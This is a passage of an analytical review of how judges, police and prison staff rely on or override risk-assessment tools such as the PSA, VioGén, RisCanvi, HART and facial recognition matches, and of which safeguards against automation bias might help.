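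The best evidence also comes from very few officials. In their earlier paper, Ben-Michael and colleagues describe the interim cases as hearings before a single judge. Griffin and colleagues refer to "Commissioners" in the plural, but the trial still reflects the habits of a few officials in one county. Judges differed widely in Angelova and colleagues' study, so another judge might have responded quite differently. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) explores this problem by replacing the real judge in the Dane County data with several simulated ones, to see how their biases change the estimated effect of the PSA.

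The Dane County trial was the first in a series with real judges. *Triage Score* (2026) draws on another randomised trial of the PSA, in four counties in Utah. Judges there make the first decision about release without a hearing. They log into an online system and read the charges, a police officer's sworn account, the results of any record search they choose to run and, in randomly selected cases, the PSA. The researchers could therefore see everything the judge saw, which was not possible in Dane County. Because the Utah judges never meet the defendant, they have less to weigh against the score and might defer to it more than judges in a courtroom would.

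Evidence about long-term effects is the scarcest. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi acknowledge this and call for studies that follow overrides over time. The Dane County trial was not designed to detect a gradual loss of skill or confidence, because the judge stayed in practice by deciding half of the cases without the PSA. The concern described earlier is about officials who see a score in every case for years, and recruits who have never worked without one.

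Dane County has since moved to that arrangement. *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019), a memo from the county's manager of policy and practice innovation, announced that the county would print a PSA for every eligible defendant in custody from 3 January 2020, four years before the summary of the final results. The change ended the comparison group, so nobody can use the same method to find out whether the county's officials rely on the PSA more than they did in 2019.

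The reviewers acknowledge that they did not search the literature exhaustively, that they covered mainly work in English from 2010 to 2025, and that the good studies they found concern a few tools, mostly in American courts. Judges in countries that train or appoint them differently may not treat a score the same way.

### Parole boards

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi include parole in their review, but their conclusion that effects are modest mentions only pretrial and sentencing decisions. The one parole board study they list among research on people working with algorithms is Berk's 2017 assessment of the forecasts used in Pennsylvania. They discuss the kind of model the board used but not how its members responded to it. Their conclusion about judges therefore can't be assumed to apply to parole.

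Parole boards might behave differently from bail judges. A bail judge hears from a prosecutor and a defence lawyer on the day, and her decision covers weeks or months. A parole board decides whether someone convicted should leave prison early, and it may have little to go on except a file and a short interview, so a score could easily carry more weight. But a board also sees how a prisoner has behaved over many years, which a bail judge can't, and this might make its members more willing to override a score based on his distant past.

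Former members of Louisiana's parole board told ProPublica that some colleagues refused everyone with a moderate or high TIGER score. This is the most direct evidence of deference, and the review does not find the same behaviour among judges. But the former members were describing other people's votes from memory, and those colleagues may have had further reasons that they did not share.

The board's records could help settle the matter. Between 2018 and July 2024, its members had TIGER scores but could still release people rated "moderate", so a researcher could compare prisoners just above and just below the cut-off for a low rating. The comparison would require individual members' votes, not just the panels' decisions, because a low rating could already reduce the number of votes a prisoner needed. Panels would therefore have released more of the prisoners just below the cut-off even if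 every member had ignored the score.

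## Evidence from police and prisons

Spanish police reportedly keep the risk level their software assigns in about 95% of cases, while the judge in Dane County followed the PSA's recommendation in about 75%. These figures are not strong evidence that police defer more than judges do. The Spanish figure is old, and the rules now let officers change a risk level in only one direction, which raises the share of levels they keep, however often they disagree with the software.

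### How VioGén rates a woman's risk

Spain's Interior Ministry launched VioGén, a system for rating the risk of repeated partner violence, in 2007. Police use it throughout Spain except in Catalonia and the Basque Country, which have their own tools. The ministry's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), the protocol that now governs the system, records more than 831,500 women and 7.1 million assessments since the launch.

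When a woman in Spain reports an attack, a police officer fills in a form about her case. *Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España* (Martínez Garay, 2025), an evaluation by researchers in Valencia, describes the version that police began using in 2019. It has 35 indicators, which cover the history of violence, the man's behaviour, the woman's vulnerability, any children, and aggravating circumstances. Officers are supposed to let the woman tell her story freely and find the answers in it, rather than read out the questions. They should also check what she says with witnesses and other sources, although in practice she remains the main source.

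A formula then weights the answers and produces a risk level. The ministry has never published the weights. Since 2019 the form has also included a separate scale for the risk of homicide. The designers built this scale after finding that only 13 of the 35 indicators were statistically associated with homicide. A high result on it automatically raises a low overall rating.

Until 2025, VioGén had five risk levels: negligible, low, medium, high and extreme. A new protocol, which took effect at the end of June 2025, abolished "negligible", partly because some women with that rating later suffered serious attacks. The ministry had already moved police to a new platform, VioGén-2, in October 2024, according to *The new protocol adapts the operating procedure* (2025) from Spain's Ministry of Territorial Policy. The system still does not use machine learning, and its cut-offs do not change as new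 cases come in.

Each level brings a fixed set of police measures. At the lower levels, a woman mostly gets advice and follow-up calls. At the extreme level, officers guard her in person around the clock, watch her children's schools and closely monitor the man's movements. According to Martínez Garay, the officer cannot swap these measures for others. The officer also writes a personal safety plan for the woman, but the plan cannot drop any measure the level requires.

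The protocol allows the officer to raise the rating if he sees signs of danger that the form does not capture, but not to lower it. It also states that the officer makes the final decision, "in agreement or disagreement" with the system. This is only partly true, because an officer who thinks a rating is too high cannot act on that disagreement.

### Where the 95% figure comes from

The 95% figure appears in several places, which makes it look better supported than it is. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020), an article by a non-profit that studies automated decisions, attributes it to a 2014 study. Eticas' *Auditoría Externa de VioGén* (2022), an outside audit by a Spanish foundation, attributes it to a 2014 work by Zurita Bayona, presumably the same study. A later Eticas summary, *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk*, repeats the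 figure in the present tense without a date. The New York Times' *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* attributes it to Spanish officials, who may have made a newer count or repeated the old one.

So all of these could rest on a single study. The ministry also issued new protocols in 2016, 2019 and 2025, so the study describes a system that officers no longer use. No override rate since the 2025 revision seems to be public. Even if the ministry published one, it would be hard to compare with the old figure. Officers no longer need to raise a woman's rating from "negligible" to "low", so overrides could become rarer without officers becoming more deferential.

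The one-way rule makes the figure harder still to interpret. Suppose an officer handles 100 cases. He thinks the rating is right in 80 of them, too low in 5 and too high in 15. He raises the 5 and can do nothing about the 15, so the records show that he kept the rating in 95% of cases, although he agreed with it in only 80%. (AlgorithmWatch mentions only the power to raise a score when it cites the 2014 study, but the rules may have been different then.)

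Officers can also disagree with a rating without affecting the override rate. The 2025 protocol lets them complete the first form as often as necessary for up to 72 hours, and only the last version counts. This is meant to let them replace "don't know" answers with facts. But an officer who found a rating implausibly low could also change the answer to a doubtful question, and the new rating would count as the system's own.

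### What the homicide figures can show

In January 2022 Lobna Hemid's husband beat her with a piece of a broken shoe rack at their home near Madrid. VioGén rated her risk as low, the police accepted the rating, and she went home without further protection. Seven weeks later he stabbed her to death.

Hemid may have died because the police deferred to the rating, but the reported facts point at least as much to an earlier failure to gather information. According to the New York Times, a police report noted that Hemid was tired and wanted to end the interview. Her neighbours, who had heard her screams, said the police never questioned them. An officer might have saved her by overriding the rating, or by questioning the neighbours before filling in the form.

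The New York Times also reported that at least 247 women had been killed by a partner or ex-partner after a VioGén assessment. The Interior Ministry declined to disclose their ratings. Reports from a Spanish judicial agency gave risk ratings for 98 women killed by their partners, and 55 of those ratings were negligible or low. The ministry said such figures are misleading because some of the killings came more than a year after the first assessment and others were committed by a different partner.

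A more basic problem is that 55 out of 98 means little without knowing how many women get low ratings in general. The same article reports that 83% of active cases had a low-risk rating. If the ratings had no predictive value, about 81 of the 98 women should have been in that group.

| | Expected if the ratings carried no information | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible or low | 81 | 55 |
| Medium, high or extreme | 17 | 43 |

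The women who were killed had therefore been rated medium or above about two and a half times as often as they would have been by chance. This comparison is rough because the 83% describes cases open at one moment in 2024, while the killings appear in reports from 2010 to 2022, and because police protection may have prevented some deaths among the women with higher ratings. Still, the figure that seems to show that VioGén fails is also some evidence that its ratings are informative.

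VioGén's ratings of the 98 women are not evidence that officers defer to the software, because there is no comparison group of similar women whose risk officers judged without it. VioGén helped if officers working alone would have rated 70 of the 98 as low risk, and did serious harm if they would have rated only 30 that way, but nobody knows which number is closer to the truth.

Homicide is also extremely rare, affecting about 0.03% of the 814,000 victims in the system, according to the ministry. This makes the trade-off between false positives and false negatives especially severe. Martínez Garay's team criticises VioGén on other grounds but thinks people should be cautious about blaming it for failing to predict killings.

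### How well the ratings predict new attacks

VioGén is better at identifying safe cases than dangerous ones. Martínez Garay summarises a 2016 study of 407 women. The researchers, who included the system's developers, checked for new complaints after three months.

| VioGén's rating | New complaint | No new complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Low, medium or high | 17 | 179 |
| Negligible | 3 | 208 |

VioGén had rated 17 of the 20 women who made a new complaint as being at some risk. But more than 90% of the women it rated at some risk made no new complaint. A larger 2019 study, with 7,147 new complaints, set the cutoff between "low" and "medium" risk instead and found an AUC of only 0.62, below the range for the American pretrial tools.

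The designers accept many false positives because they would rather protect a woman needlessly than leave her exposed. Some of the false positives may not be errors, since police protection may have kept the woman safe. The 2019 study includes an attempt to test this, using 194 cases that had received some risk rating but no police protection. The repeat rate in those cases was 38.7%, compared with 13.6% in cases with protection.

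Martínez Garay's team conclude from this that the measures work, although they warn that the unprotected group was small. The unprotected cases were also ones that police had closed and then reopened after a new complaint, so the researchers had picked a group in which things had already gone wrong. The protection probably helps, but the comparison likely exaggerates the effect.

### The designers' defence

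Antonio Pueyo, a psychologist who has long advised on VioGén, told the New York Times that investigations used to depend on "the experience of the policeman". In his example, a woman attacked late at night meets a young, inexperienced officer, and VioGén could help him recognise a danger he would otherwise miss. Juan José López Ossorio, who helped to create the system and works for the ministry, said that human judgement will always fail in some cases too.

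On this view, a high agreement rate is partly the aim. If two officers would rate the same woman's risk differently because one thinks a husband is entitled to check his wife's phone, she is better off if both accept the form's result. The government also reports that repeat attacks have fallen from 40% to 15% of cases since 2007. But Spain changed its laws, police training and much else in the same period, so no one can tell how much of the fall is due to VioGén.

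The officer's opinions also go into the form, which weakens the defence. Two policewomen told Martínez Garay's team that nearly every indicator requires the officer to judge something first, and the head of a forensic unit in Valencia agreed. An officer has to decide whether a man's jealousy is exaggerated, and may have to decide whether sex was forced when a woman gave in because earlier refusals had led to furious shouting. Although the formula treats identical answers identically, two officers may answer differently after hearing the same story. VioGén probably reduces the effect of bias at the end of the assessment but leaves much of it in the answers at the beginning, where it is harder to see.

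It is also unclear whether VioGén's ratings are fair to all groups of women. In a national survey, 24.7% of women born abroad had suffered physical or sexual violence from a partner, compared with 12.7% of women born in Spain. Yet Martínez Garay's team found that women born abroad were underrepresented at VioGén's higher risk levels. The team treats this as a warning sign rather than proof of bias, because the ministry releases so little data. If the ratings do understate these women's risk, an officer who recognized this would have good reason to use his power to raise their ratings.

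### RisCanvi in Catalan prisons

Catalonia's prison service uses RisCanvi to estimate five kinds of risk, including violent reoffending. The results inform decisions about how strictly to hold prisoners and whether to let them move towards release. Martínez Garay's team examined only the violence scale. As with VioGén, they found it was fairly good at identifying people who would not reoffend but much worse at identifying those who would.

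The people in charge of RisCanvi seem to know this and, by the team's account, have sensibly concluded that a low score should help a prisoner get better conditions, while a high score should not automatically make his conditions harsher. Officials would then defer only to low scores, which deserve more trust. But the team found no clear guidelines to that effect, and the idea seems not to have reached the courts that review these decisions, where prosecutors tend to give great weight to a medium or high score without considering how often it is wrong.

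Commentators often say that prison staff change only about 3% of RisCanvi's results. This figure is unconfirmed, and an argument about deference should not depend on it. Even if it is right, it would measure deference no better than VioGén's 95%. The Catalan government publishes far more anonymised data on RisCanvi than the Spanish government does on VioGén, so researchers could perhaps check the figure fairly easily.

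Ujué Agudo, a psychologist who studies how people respond to automated advice, ran an experiment on reactions to a system like RisCanvi. In *Basque Country*, an AlgorithmWatch article on the region's police tool, she said that when the algorithm is wrong, people doubt themselves and then change their minds, rather than following it blindly. She also said that people choosing between low, medium and high tend to pick the middle because they fear being responsible for a severe outcome. If prison staff react in the same way, a wrong score could sway even those who had reached the right answer on their own. But an experiment cannot show how often this happens in a prison, where staff may have known the prisoner for years.

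### Durham's HART

Unlike VioGén, HART, the Durham custody tool described earlier, used machine learning. It was a random forest of 509 decision trees. Each tree sorted a person into a risk category through a series of questions, and the most common category became the prediction. HART used 34 facts about the person, most of them about criminal history. It predicted whether the person would commit a serious offence in the next two years ("high" risk), only a less serious one ("moderate") or none ("low").

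HART's designers considered it worse to rate a dangerous person as low risk than to rate a harmless person as high risk, so they built the model to make the second mistake more often. This weakens chief constable Michael Barton's case for using HART to correct over-cautious officers, because an officer who deferred to the tool might still have been too cautious.

Durham stopped using HART in 2020, reportedly because keeping the model up to date took too many resources. Barton's warning that officers might lack the confidence to override the tool is plausible, but his force never backed it with an override rate, and HART provides very little data on the question. The length of time a tool stays in use also limits how dependent on it officials can become. Durham's custody officers had used HART for only about four years when they went back to deciding without it.

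### Arrests after facial recognition matches

A facial recognition match is decision support in the sense used here, even though the software does not recommend an arrest, because it gives an officer a name and leaves the officer to decide what to do next. Police policies commonly classify a match as only a lead, as the US Justice Department's does, so an officer who arrests someone on the match alone is treating it as a conclusive identification.

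In the best-known case, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. Software had matched a poor image from the shop's security camera with an old driving-licence photograph of him. Detectives then put his photograph in a line-up and showed it to a security contractor, who picked him out. She had not been there during the theft and had only watched the video. Police held Williams for about 30 hours before it became clear that they had arrested the wrong man.

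The detectives had formally checked the match, since a person had confirmed it. But the software had searched a large collection of photographs for a face that resembled the thief's, so anyone it found was likely to look like him. A witness was therefore likely to pick that person from a line-up whether or not he was guilty, and the line-up added little to the software's finding. A useful check would have drawn on something other than the suspect's face, such as where he was on the day of the theft.

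In January 2025 the Washington Post reported that 15 of the 23 American police departments whose records it examined had arrested people after a facial recognition match without any independent evidence against them. Many of these arrests broke the departments' own rules. Later that year, New York police arrested a man after a facial recognition match and a photo line-up, although he was about eight inches taller than the person the victim had described.

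Under a 2024 settlement with Williams, Detroit police may no longer arrest anyone based on a match alone, or on a match followed directly by a line-up. This rule is more specific than a general reminder that a match is only a lead, because it rules out the check that failed.

These cases prove that some officers follow a match when they should have looked further, which the VioGén figures don't prove. They don't show how common this is, because wrongful arrests become public when someone sues or a journalist investigates, while matches that officers check and discard go unreported. Researchers therefore can't calculate an agreement rate for facial recognition or compare it with the one for judges.

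### Why police seem to agree more than judges

Much of the gap between 95% agreement in Spain and 75% in Dane County could come from the rule that Spanish officers may only raise a rating. The Dane County judge saw the PSA's advice in 948 cases and departed from it in 232, where she was more lenient in 162 and harsher in 70. If she had been allowed to depart from the advice only by being harsher, she would have kept it in 878 cases, or 93%, and appeared more deferential even though her opinions were the same.

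This calculation assumes that the judge would have made the same harsh decisions under the new rule, so it is not a test. It also compares a choice between two kinds of bail with a scale of five risk levels. But it shows that the gap could exist even if Spanish officers disagreed with VioGén about as often as the judge disagreed with the PSA.

Officers may also agree with VioGén's ratings more often because they fill in the form themselves. The PSA uses facts from court records, and the judge has no say in them. A VioGén rating is based on the officer's own answers, so it already reflects much of what he thinks about the case and should surprise him less. No study seems to have tested this. Researchers could have several officers fill in the form from the same recorded interview, then ask half of them to review the rating from their own form and the other half to review the rating from a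 colleague's.

Lack of time is a more popular explanation, but it doesn't fit the first assessment in Spain very well. AlgorithmWatch reports that a woman's first visit to the police takes at least a couple of hours, while a bail hearing may take a few minutes. Time pressure is more plausible in later assessments. A police union told the New York Times that in some places one officer looks after more than 100 victims. An officer with that workload may well keep the existing rating for lack of time to reconsider it, though this too is untested.

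The presence of a lawyer may matter more. In Dane County, the prosecution and the defence could both see the PSA, and whichever side disliked the score had a reason to challenge it. In Spain, a woman who reports abuse often faces the police officer without a lawyer. One victim, Luz, told the New York Times that police repeatedly rated her as low risk because she was too frightened and ashamed to tell them everything. She got her rating raised to extreme only after she began working with a specialist lawyer. But lawyers can also defer to a score. Hemid's brother-in-law said that when he asked her public lawyer for help, he was told that the police would do nothing because her score was low. These are anecdotes, and no one has compared ratings with and without a lawyer present.

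VioGén's ratings also commit resources, which a bail recommendation mostly does not. A police commander in Seville said that his teams receive about 20 new cases a day and could not protect every victim. An officer who raises a rating to "extreme" is asking colleagues to guard someone day and night, and may hesitate to do that on a hunch. Eticas claims that the system assigns only as many extreme ratings as the available resources can cover. The 2025 protocol uses fixed cut-offs, so the software probably does not work that way today, although whoever set the cut-offs may have taken a budget into account.

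If limited resources discourage overrides, officers should raise ratings less often when the next level requires many more resources, and less often in understaffed stations than in well-staffed ones. The ministry presumably has the records to check both predictions but has published no such analysis.

Spanish judges also receive VioGén's rating when they decide whether to impose a restraining order, so their use of the tool can be compared with that of the police. Martínez Garay's team interviewed nine of the 16 judges who handle violence against women in the Valencia region, along with police and forensic staff. They concluded that the rating determines the level of police protection but is only one piece of evidence in court. This fits the idea that the rules for using a tool matter more than the profession of the person who uses it.

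Interviews, however, are weak evidence of how much a risk rating sways judges, because the judges may not know themselves. In 2016 a judge near Seville refused Stefany González Escarraman a restraining order, citing her negligible risk rating and her husband's lack of a criminal record. Her husband killed her about a month later. Judges can ask forensic staff for a fuller assessment, which could expose a bad rating, but they rarely do. Forensic staff carried out only 117 such assessments with the VioGén form in the year to March 2022.

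The Basque police give a reason to doubt that officers simply accept a tool's output. Their tool, EPV-R, scores a case on 20 questions, and officers may raise the result but not lower it, as with VioGén. Oskar Fernandez, a chief inspector who helped to develop the force's computer platform, told AlgorithmWatch that "we normally increase" the risk level. Officers may have good reason to do so, because a preliminary study in 2022 found that EPV-R gave a low rating to 53% of the cases that had been classed as high risk. However, the force doesn't record how often officers raise the level, so Fernandez's statement is the only evidence that they do.

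## Why officials defer or resist, and which safeguards help

An official may follow a score for several reasons at once, and a safeguard that addresses one may not affect the others. For example, a prison officer who follows scores out of fatigue needs fewer files, but a judge who follows them for fear of press criticism needs some protection from blame. Most proposed safeguards are plausible, but very few have been tested with real officials.

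*Assessing AI for Criminal Justice* (2026) is a good guide to current American advice. This voluntary framework from the Council on Criminal Justice, the policy organisation for which RAND prepared its taxonomy, defines meaningful human oversight as review by someone with access to information, enough time, training, authority to override, documentation and accountability. Each requirement addresses a cause of deference, but the framework does not show how well any of them works.

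### A number seen first

Anchoring is the tendency to keep a final estimate close to a number seen earlier. Suppose a Montana judge would have put Daniel's risk of a new arrest at 25% after reading his file. If she sees the forecast of 43% first, she may settle on 38% and believe she worked it out herself.

A score can also change what she thinks about. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, cites experiments in which judges, law students and lay people made simulated bail and sentencing decisions. Risk scores led them to give more weight to risk and less to other considerations. An agreement rate would not detect this effect, because a judge might override the recommendation and still spend the whole hearing on how dangerous Daniel is, when she would otherwise have asked whether he would lose his job if jailed.

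One safeguard is to have a judge decide before seeing the score. The judge would read the facts, record a provisional decision, open the score and then record a final decision, giving a reason if it differs from the first. This would take little work with the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), since the printout already lists the nine facts behind the score and the court could move the results to a second page. The court would also learn how often its judges change their decisions after seeing the score.

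Laboratory studies routinely have participants decide before they see the algorithm's output, but mainly to measure reliance. Testing whether this order reduces reliance would require comparing judges who decide first with judges who see everything at once, and no court seems to have made that comparison. The procedure could also lead a judge to give the output too little weight, if pride made her stick to her first answer.

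### Workload, complacency and the control problem

People who supervise a reliable machine tend to stop checking it. Their attention falls as the machine grows more reliable, because they hardly ever find anything wrong. Researchers on human-machine systems call this the control problem and have studied it mostly in aircraft, ships, cars and factories. Experts are about as prone to it as novices, and training offers little protection. Green, citing a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, notes that automation bias persisted even when people were explicitly told to verify the system's output.

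The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that if an organisation installs a computer because it makes better decisions than people do, a person can't check it properly by making the decision again. The person can only judge whether the output looks acceptable.

Complacency matters most with a tool that is good but not excellent, as some invented figures show.

| Tool | Wrong outputs per 1,000 | Share the officer catches | Wrong outputs that get through |
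|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 200 | 90% | 20 |
| Good | 50 | 40% | 30 |
| Nearly perfect | 5 | 0% | 5 |

The good tool makes a quarter as many mistakes as the poor one, yet more mistakes get past the officer because she has relaxed. With the nearly perfect tool, her review adds almost nothing, but this hardly matters because the tool makes so few mistakes.

Risk assessment instruments with an AUC around 0.7 are far from perfect. On this account, a judge should see enough odd recommendations to stay alert, which is consistent with the frequent overrides in Dane County. The same account suggests that a better instrument could make judges less careful.

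But people may not notice that a tool is weak. Green cites a study of live facial recognition in London, where police judged the computer's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Complacency depends on how reliable a tool *seems*, and in criminal justice that can be quite different from how reliable it is. In the 2016 study of VioGén, an officer who accepted every "negligible" rating would have been wrong about only three women. Most of this success would have happened without the software, since few women in the study made a new complaint at all, but to the officer the rating would seem almost never wrong.

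Complacency seems to be worse when other tasks compete for attention, so limiting caseloads is a sensible response. In the invented prison described earlier, a cap of 20 files a day would have kept the 100 minutes the officer needed for overrides. The Council on Criminal Justice includes "sufficient time" in its definition of oversight but sets no number of minutes or files, so a manager under pressure could call almost any amount sufficient. A second reviewer may help less than expected, because people often make less effort when they share a task.

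Managers could also plant check cases. Suppose they add 40 invented files to each officer's caseload over a year. The score is wrong in 20 of them, because someone has entered another person's convictions, and right in the other 20. One officer questions 15 of the wrong scores and her colleague questions three, while each questions one of the right scores. The two officers might look the same in an ordinary override log. The files with correct scores are necessary because without them an officer who questioned everything would appear to perform best.

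Planting files with known errors avoids the selective labels problem, since the managers know which scores are wrong. It may also keep officers more alert, because it in effect makes the system less reliable, but the evidence for that is still limited. The method works best for clerical errors. A file like Ruben's is much harder to use. The formula calculated his "moderate" score correctly but left out his six clean years, so managers would first have to agree on the right answer.

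### Unequal blame

An official who follows a score can share the blame with the tool, but she is solely responsible if she departs from it. Albright, for example, suggests that a lenient recommendation shields a judge from criticism.

Suppose a judge feels one unit of discomfort when she detains someone. If she releases a man and he commits a crime, the blame causes her 10 units of discomfort if she overrode the tool and 4 if she followed it. She will release people against the tool's advice only when their risk is below 10% (1 ÷ 10), but with its advice she will release anyone below 25% (1 ÷ 4). She will therefore release a defendant whose risk she puts at 15% if the tool recommends release and detain him if it doesn't, even though her estimate of his risk is the same in both cases.

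A judge risks less blame when she overrides the tool to be harsher, because nobody can show that a detained defendant would have behaved well if released. Green reports evidence from several American jurisdictions that judges frequently override release recommendations and detain defendants. Fear of blame can't fully explain overrides, however, since the Dane County judge usually departed from the PSA to be more lenient.

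Record-keeping rules can make the imbalance worse. The Council on Criminal Justice wants agencies to document every override with the operator's rationale, and to publish how often operators override the system and why. It also asks agencies to document how they make decisions, but it does not ask operators to explain why they followed the output. Following the output therefore involves less writing, which can discourage officers from overriding it.

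Requiring reasons for both would remove that incentive. Suppose the officer in the invented prison spent five minutes writing a reason for each decision, whichever way it went. Each file would take her 20 minutes, and she would have time for all 20 files. After the staff cut she would have 25 files, or 500 minutes of work, which is more than she has time for. Managers would see a growing backlog, whereas before they saw only a fall in overrides.

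The closest thing to a test is a laboratory experiment that Skitka and colleagues published in 2000. Participants whom the researchers held accountable for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, showed less automation bias. Parasuraman and Manzey did not consider the result conclusive. The experiment also concerned accountability for being right, which a form asking for reasons can't create by itself. An officer could paste "I agree with the assessment" into every file. A supervisor could at least make that risky by reading a random sample of the reasons.

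### What officials think they are supposed to do

Some officials may defer because they believe they were told to. In *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?*, Yacoby, Green and colleagues (2022) interviewed eight sitting state judges about the PSA. One judge said the court was treating the tool as a kind of pilot programme and had asked judges to go with its recommendations so that researchers could assess it. This judge often followed a recommendation even when its conditions seemed "a lot to ask" of a defendant.

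One of the researchers had attended the training and remembered it differently. The trainers had said that judges kept the final decision, but that nobody could evaluate the tool if judges never followed it. A cooperative person could easily hear that as a request to follow the tool.

The judge had looked at the case, doubted the recommendation and followed it anyway, so "automation bias" is the wrong term, and a warning about trusting computers too much would not have helped. The misunderstanding also matters for research. If judges in a trial follow a tool partly to help the researchers studying it, some of the measured deference reflects politeness towards the researchers.

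Courts can create the same confusion in their written opinions. Green argues that the *Loomis* decision gave Wisconsin's judges conflicting guidance. The court praised risk assessments as a source of reliable information but also ordered a list of warnings about them. It said that a score may inform a sentence without determining it, and it upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one anyway. But a score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, so it is useless if it may only accompany a sentence the judge has already reached. The decision leaves judges without guidance on how much a "high risk" score should influence them.

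Clearer instructions would specify what the output is for, which kinds of fact justify departing from it, and whether anyone will count departures against the official. The appendices to the Council on Criminal Justice's *AI User Decision Framework* (2026) include a template in which an agency records who reviews the outputs, what authority they retain, and whether they must review the outputs before anyone acts on them. The contract with the vendor should also state that staff can override the system.

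These are useful documents, but the trainers in the PSA case had also stated the judges' authority correctly. Yacoby and colleagues conclude that researchers need to examine how judges interpret instructions as well as the instructions themselves. An easy way to start would be to ask officials, a month after training, what they think happens to someone who often disagrees with the tool.

### Explanations, and what eight judges made of them

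Barton worried, in part, that officers may not know enough to question a recommendation. An explanation of the output ought to help, and the Council on Criminal Justice asks vendors of complex systems to supply a plain-language rationale for each case.

Yacoby and colleagues tested one kind, the counterfactual explanation, which describes a small change to the facts that would change the output. In Dane County, Daniel's explanation might be that the tool would have recommended a signature bond if he had been 23. The method looks for the record closest to the defendant's that would produce a different recommendation. The PSA has only nine inputs, so a computer can try every combination. The researchers kept those that differed from the real record by a single change.

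With such an explanation, a judge who thinks the difference between 21 and 23 is trivial would learn that Daniel's cash bail depends on it, and she could discount the recommendation. If many small changes would alter the output, she might trust the tool less in general.

The eight judges came from two states, had been judges for between 3 and 26.5 years and already used the PSA at work. In video interviews of about an hour, they thought aloud while deciding cases about invented defendants based on real records from Iowa. Each judge saw the facts and the recommendation, chose release conditions, and then saw the counterfactuals and could revise their choice. On average, each judge decided 4.4 cases.

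At first the judges mistook the hypothetical changes for real ones. One read that a defendant had missed court once instead of twice and asked if that was the current record. Others asked what the new pending charge was. When an explanation listed some changes that would make the recommendation stricter and others that would make it more lenient, several judges couldn't see how both could be true of the same defendant.

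After the researchers cleared this up, the judges ignored the explanations. The defendant hadn't changed, so they saw no reason to change the decision. One said the exercise left him more convinced he had been right.

The researchers suspected that their instructions were to blame, so for the last four judges they added a live presentation, showed how a judge might use a counterfactual, and asked each judge to explain the idea back to them. Nearly all of the judges did this well, but they still ignored the explanations, as the first four had.

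Yacoby and colleagues suggest that legal training is the obstacle. Lawyers often use counterfactuals to ask whether a victim would have been hurt if the defendant had acted differently, but not to ask what would follow if the defendant had been someone else with a shorter record. The judges wanted the explanation to tell them about the defendant, but it described the tool.

One judge came close to using the counterfactuals as the researchers had hoped. This judge said that if changing a single fact moved the recommendation several steps, it would raise questions about "the underlying math". The judge could also imagine asking about such a fact at a hearing, for instance asking the lawyers why the defendant had missed a court date long ago. Prompting questions like this might be a better use for counterfactuals than printing them on a form, but nobody in the study tried it.

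The researchers tested one layout on only eight judges, using invented defendants. Still, the result fits other work. According to Green, studies have found that explanations don't help people make better use of predictions and sometimes make them trust wrong advice more. One study found that seeing how a model worked made people worse at spotting its errors.

The PSA also shows that openness alone is not enough. Its points are public, yet one of the judges objected that a young man with no record had scored 2 for new arrest, and attributed the score to the current charge. The points almost certainly came from his age. The misreadings are also dangerous. If a judge detained someone because of a conviction that appeared only in a hypothetical, the explanation would have been worse than no explanation.

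### Skills that go unused

The worry that officials will forget how to decide without a score resembles a point Bainbridge made about industrial operators. She argued that their skills fade without use, and that classroom knowledge doesn't stick unless people apply it and see the results. The regular refresher training that the Council on Criminal Justice recommends is therefore probably not enough, at least if it consists of talks about the system's limitations.

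The direct remedy is to have officials decide some cases without the tool. If a court withheld the score in a random tenth of its cases, judges would stay in practice and the court would keep a comparison group, which Dane County gave up in January 2020. With 1,000 cases a year, the 100 without a score would give an estimate that could be off by up to about ten percentage points. The court could then detect an effect as large as the 35 points in Agency B, the hypothetical agency that relied heavily on its tool, but not one as small as the three points in Agency A.

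If the tool is helpful, withholding it for practice disadvantages the people in those 100 cases, and a defence lawyer might reasonably complain. Practice also improves judgement only if people find out how their decisions turned out, and a judge who detains someone never learns whether it was necessary. No one seems to have measured whether such practice preserves skill in courts or police stations. Judges may not need it yet if they already ignore the score.

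### Why some officials ignore the score

Several of the eight judges said they paid the PSA little attention. One claimed never to look at the recommendations when deciding cases in court, and described the tool as "totally not valid" for domestic violence. Another tended to hold people accused of sexual offences regardless of the recommendation. Both had a point, because the only thing the PSA records about the current charge is whether it is violent.

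Judges may also disregard a score because it tells them nothing new. Three of the judges said they cared more about the facts on the printout than about the results. For a judge who has read those facts and seen thousands of similar records, the score adds only the developers' weighting of them. HART or VioGén might be more useful to a young officer who has never handled such a case.

Professional identity probably contributes as well. Yacoby and colleagues compare their interviews with ethnographic studies, in which researchers observe people at work. Citing Brayne and Christin's 2020 study of police and criminal courts, they say that practitioners in these studies resist algorithms partly to protect their autonomy and partly because they fear losing their skills. If so, some officials have avoided deferring to algorithms partly because they fear becoming an extension of them.

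Judges' accounts of how they use these tools call for some caution, because judges have an interest in sounding independent and people often underestimate how much advice affects them. In the same interviews, one judge claimed to rely mostly on the case facts but also described accepting recommendations at either end of the scale and returning to the facts only in the middle. Another tended to follow the grid, for consistency, when it was close to the judge's own view. The first judge therefore looks hardest at the kind of case that the Dane County official left to the PSA when he faced "a close call". This means that two courts with the same override rate could be deferring in opposite kinds of case.

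The right response to resistance depends on whether it is justified. If judges distrust a tool in domestic violence cases, the court can check how well the tool has predicted outcomes in those cases, then either show the judges the results or stop using it there. Training judges to accept the tool without this check would amount to asking them to defer to it. The Council on Criminal Justice recommends independent validation for any system that influences decisions about liberty, and warns that opposition from a system's intended users can predict problems.

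### Green's case against relying on oversight

Many laws and policies let governments use an algorithm as long as a human oversees it. Green surveyed 41 of them, including 23 laws or bills, and thinks they have two flaws: people are bad at overseeing algorithms, and the promise of oversight makes it easier to adopt untrustworthy tools.

The first claim rests largely on the evidence above and on studies in which judges were harsher towards Black defendants than towards white defendants with the same score. None of the policies he surveyed that call for "meaningful" oversight defines that term.

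Green's second and more original claim is that an agency can deflect criticism of a tool's mistakes by replying that its officers can override it, even if they rarely catch a mistake. When something goes wrong, the blame falls on an officer who had little say in choosing the tool, while the managers and the vendor escape it. Green thinks an agency that expects to need many overrides should improve the tool or drop it.

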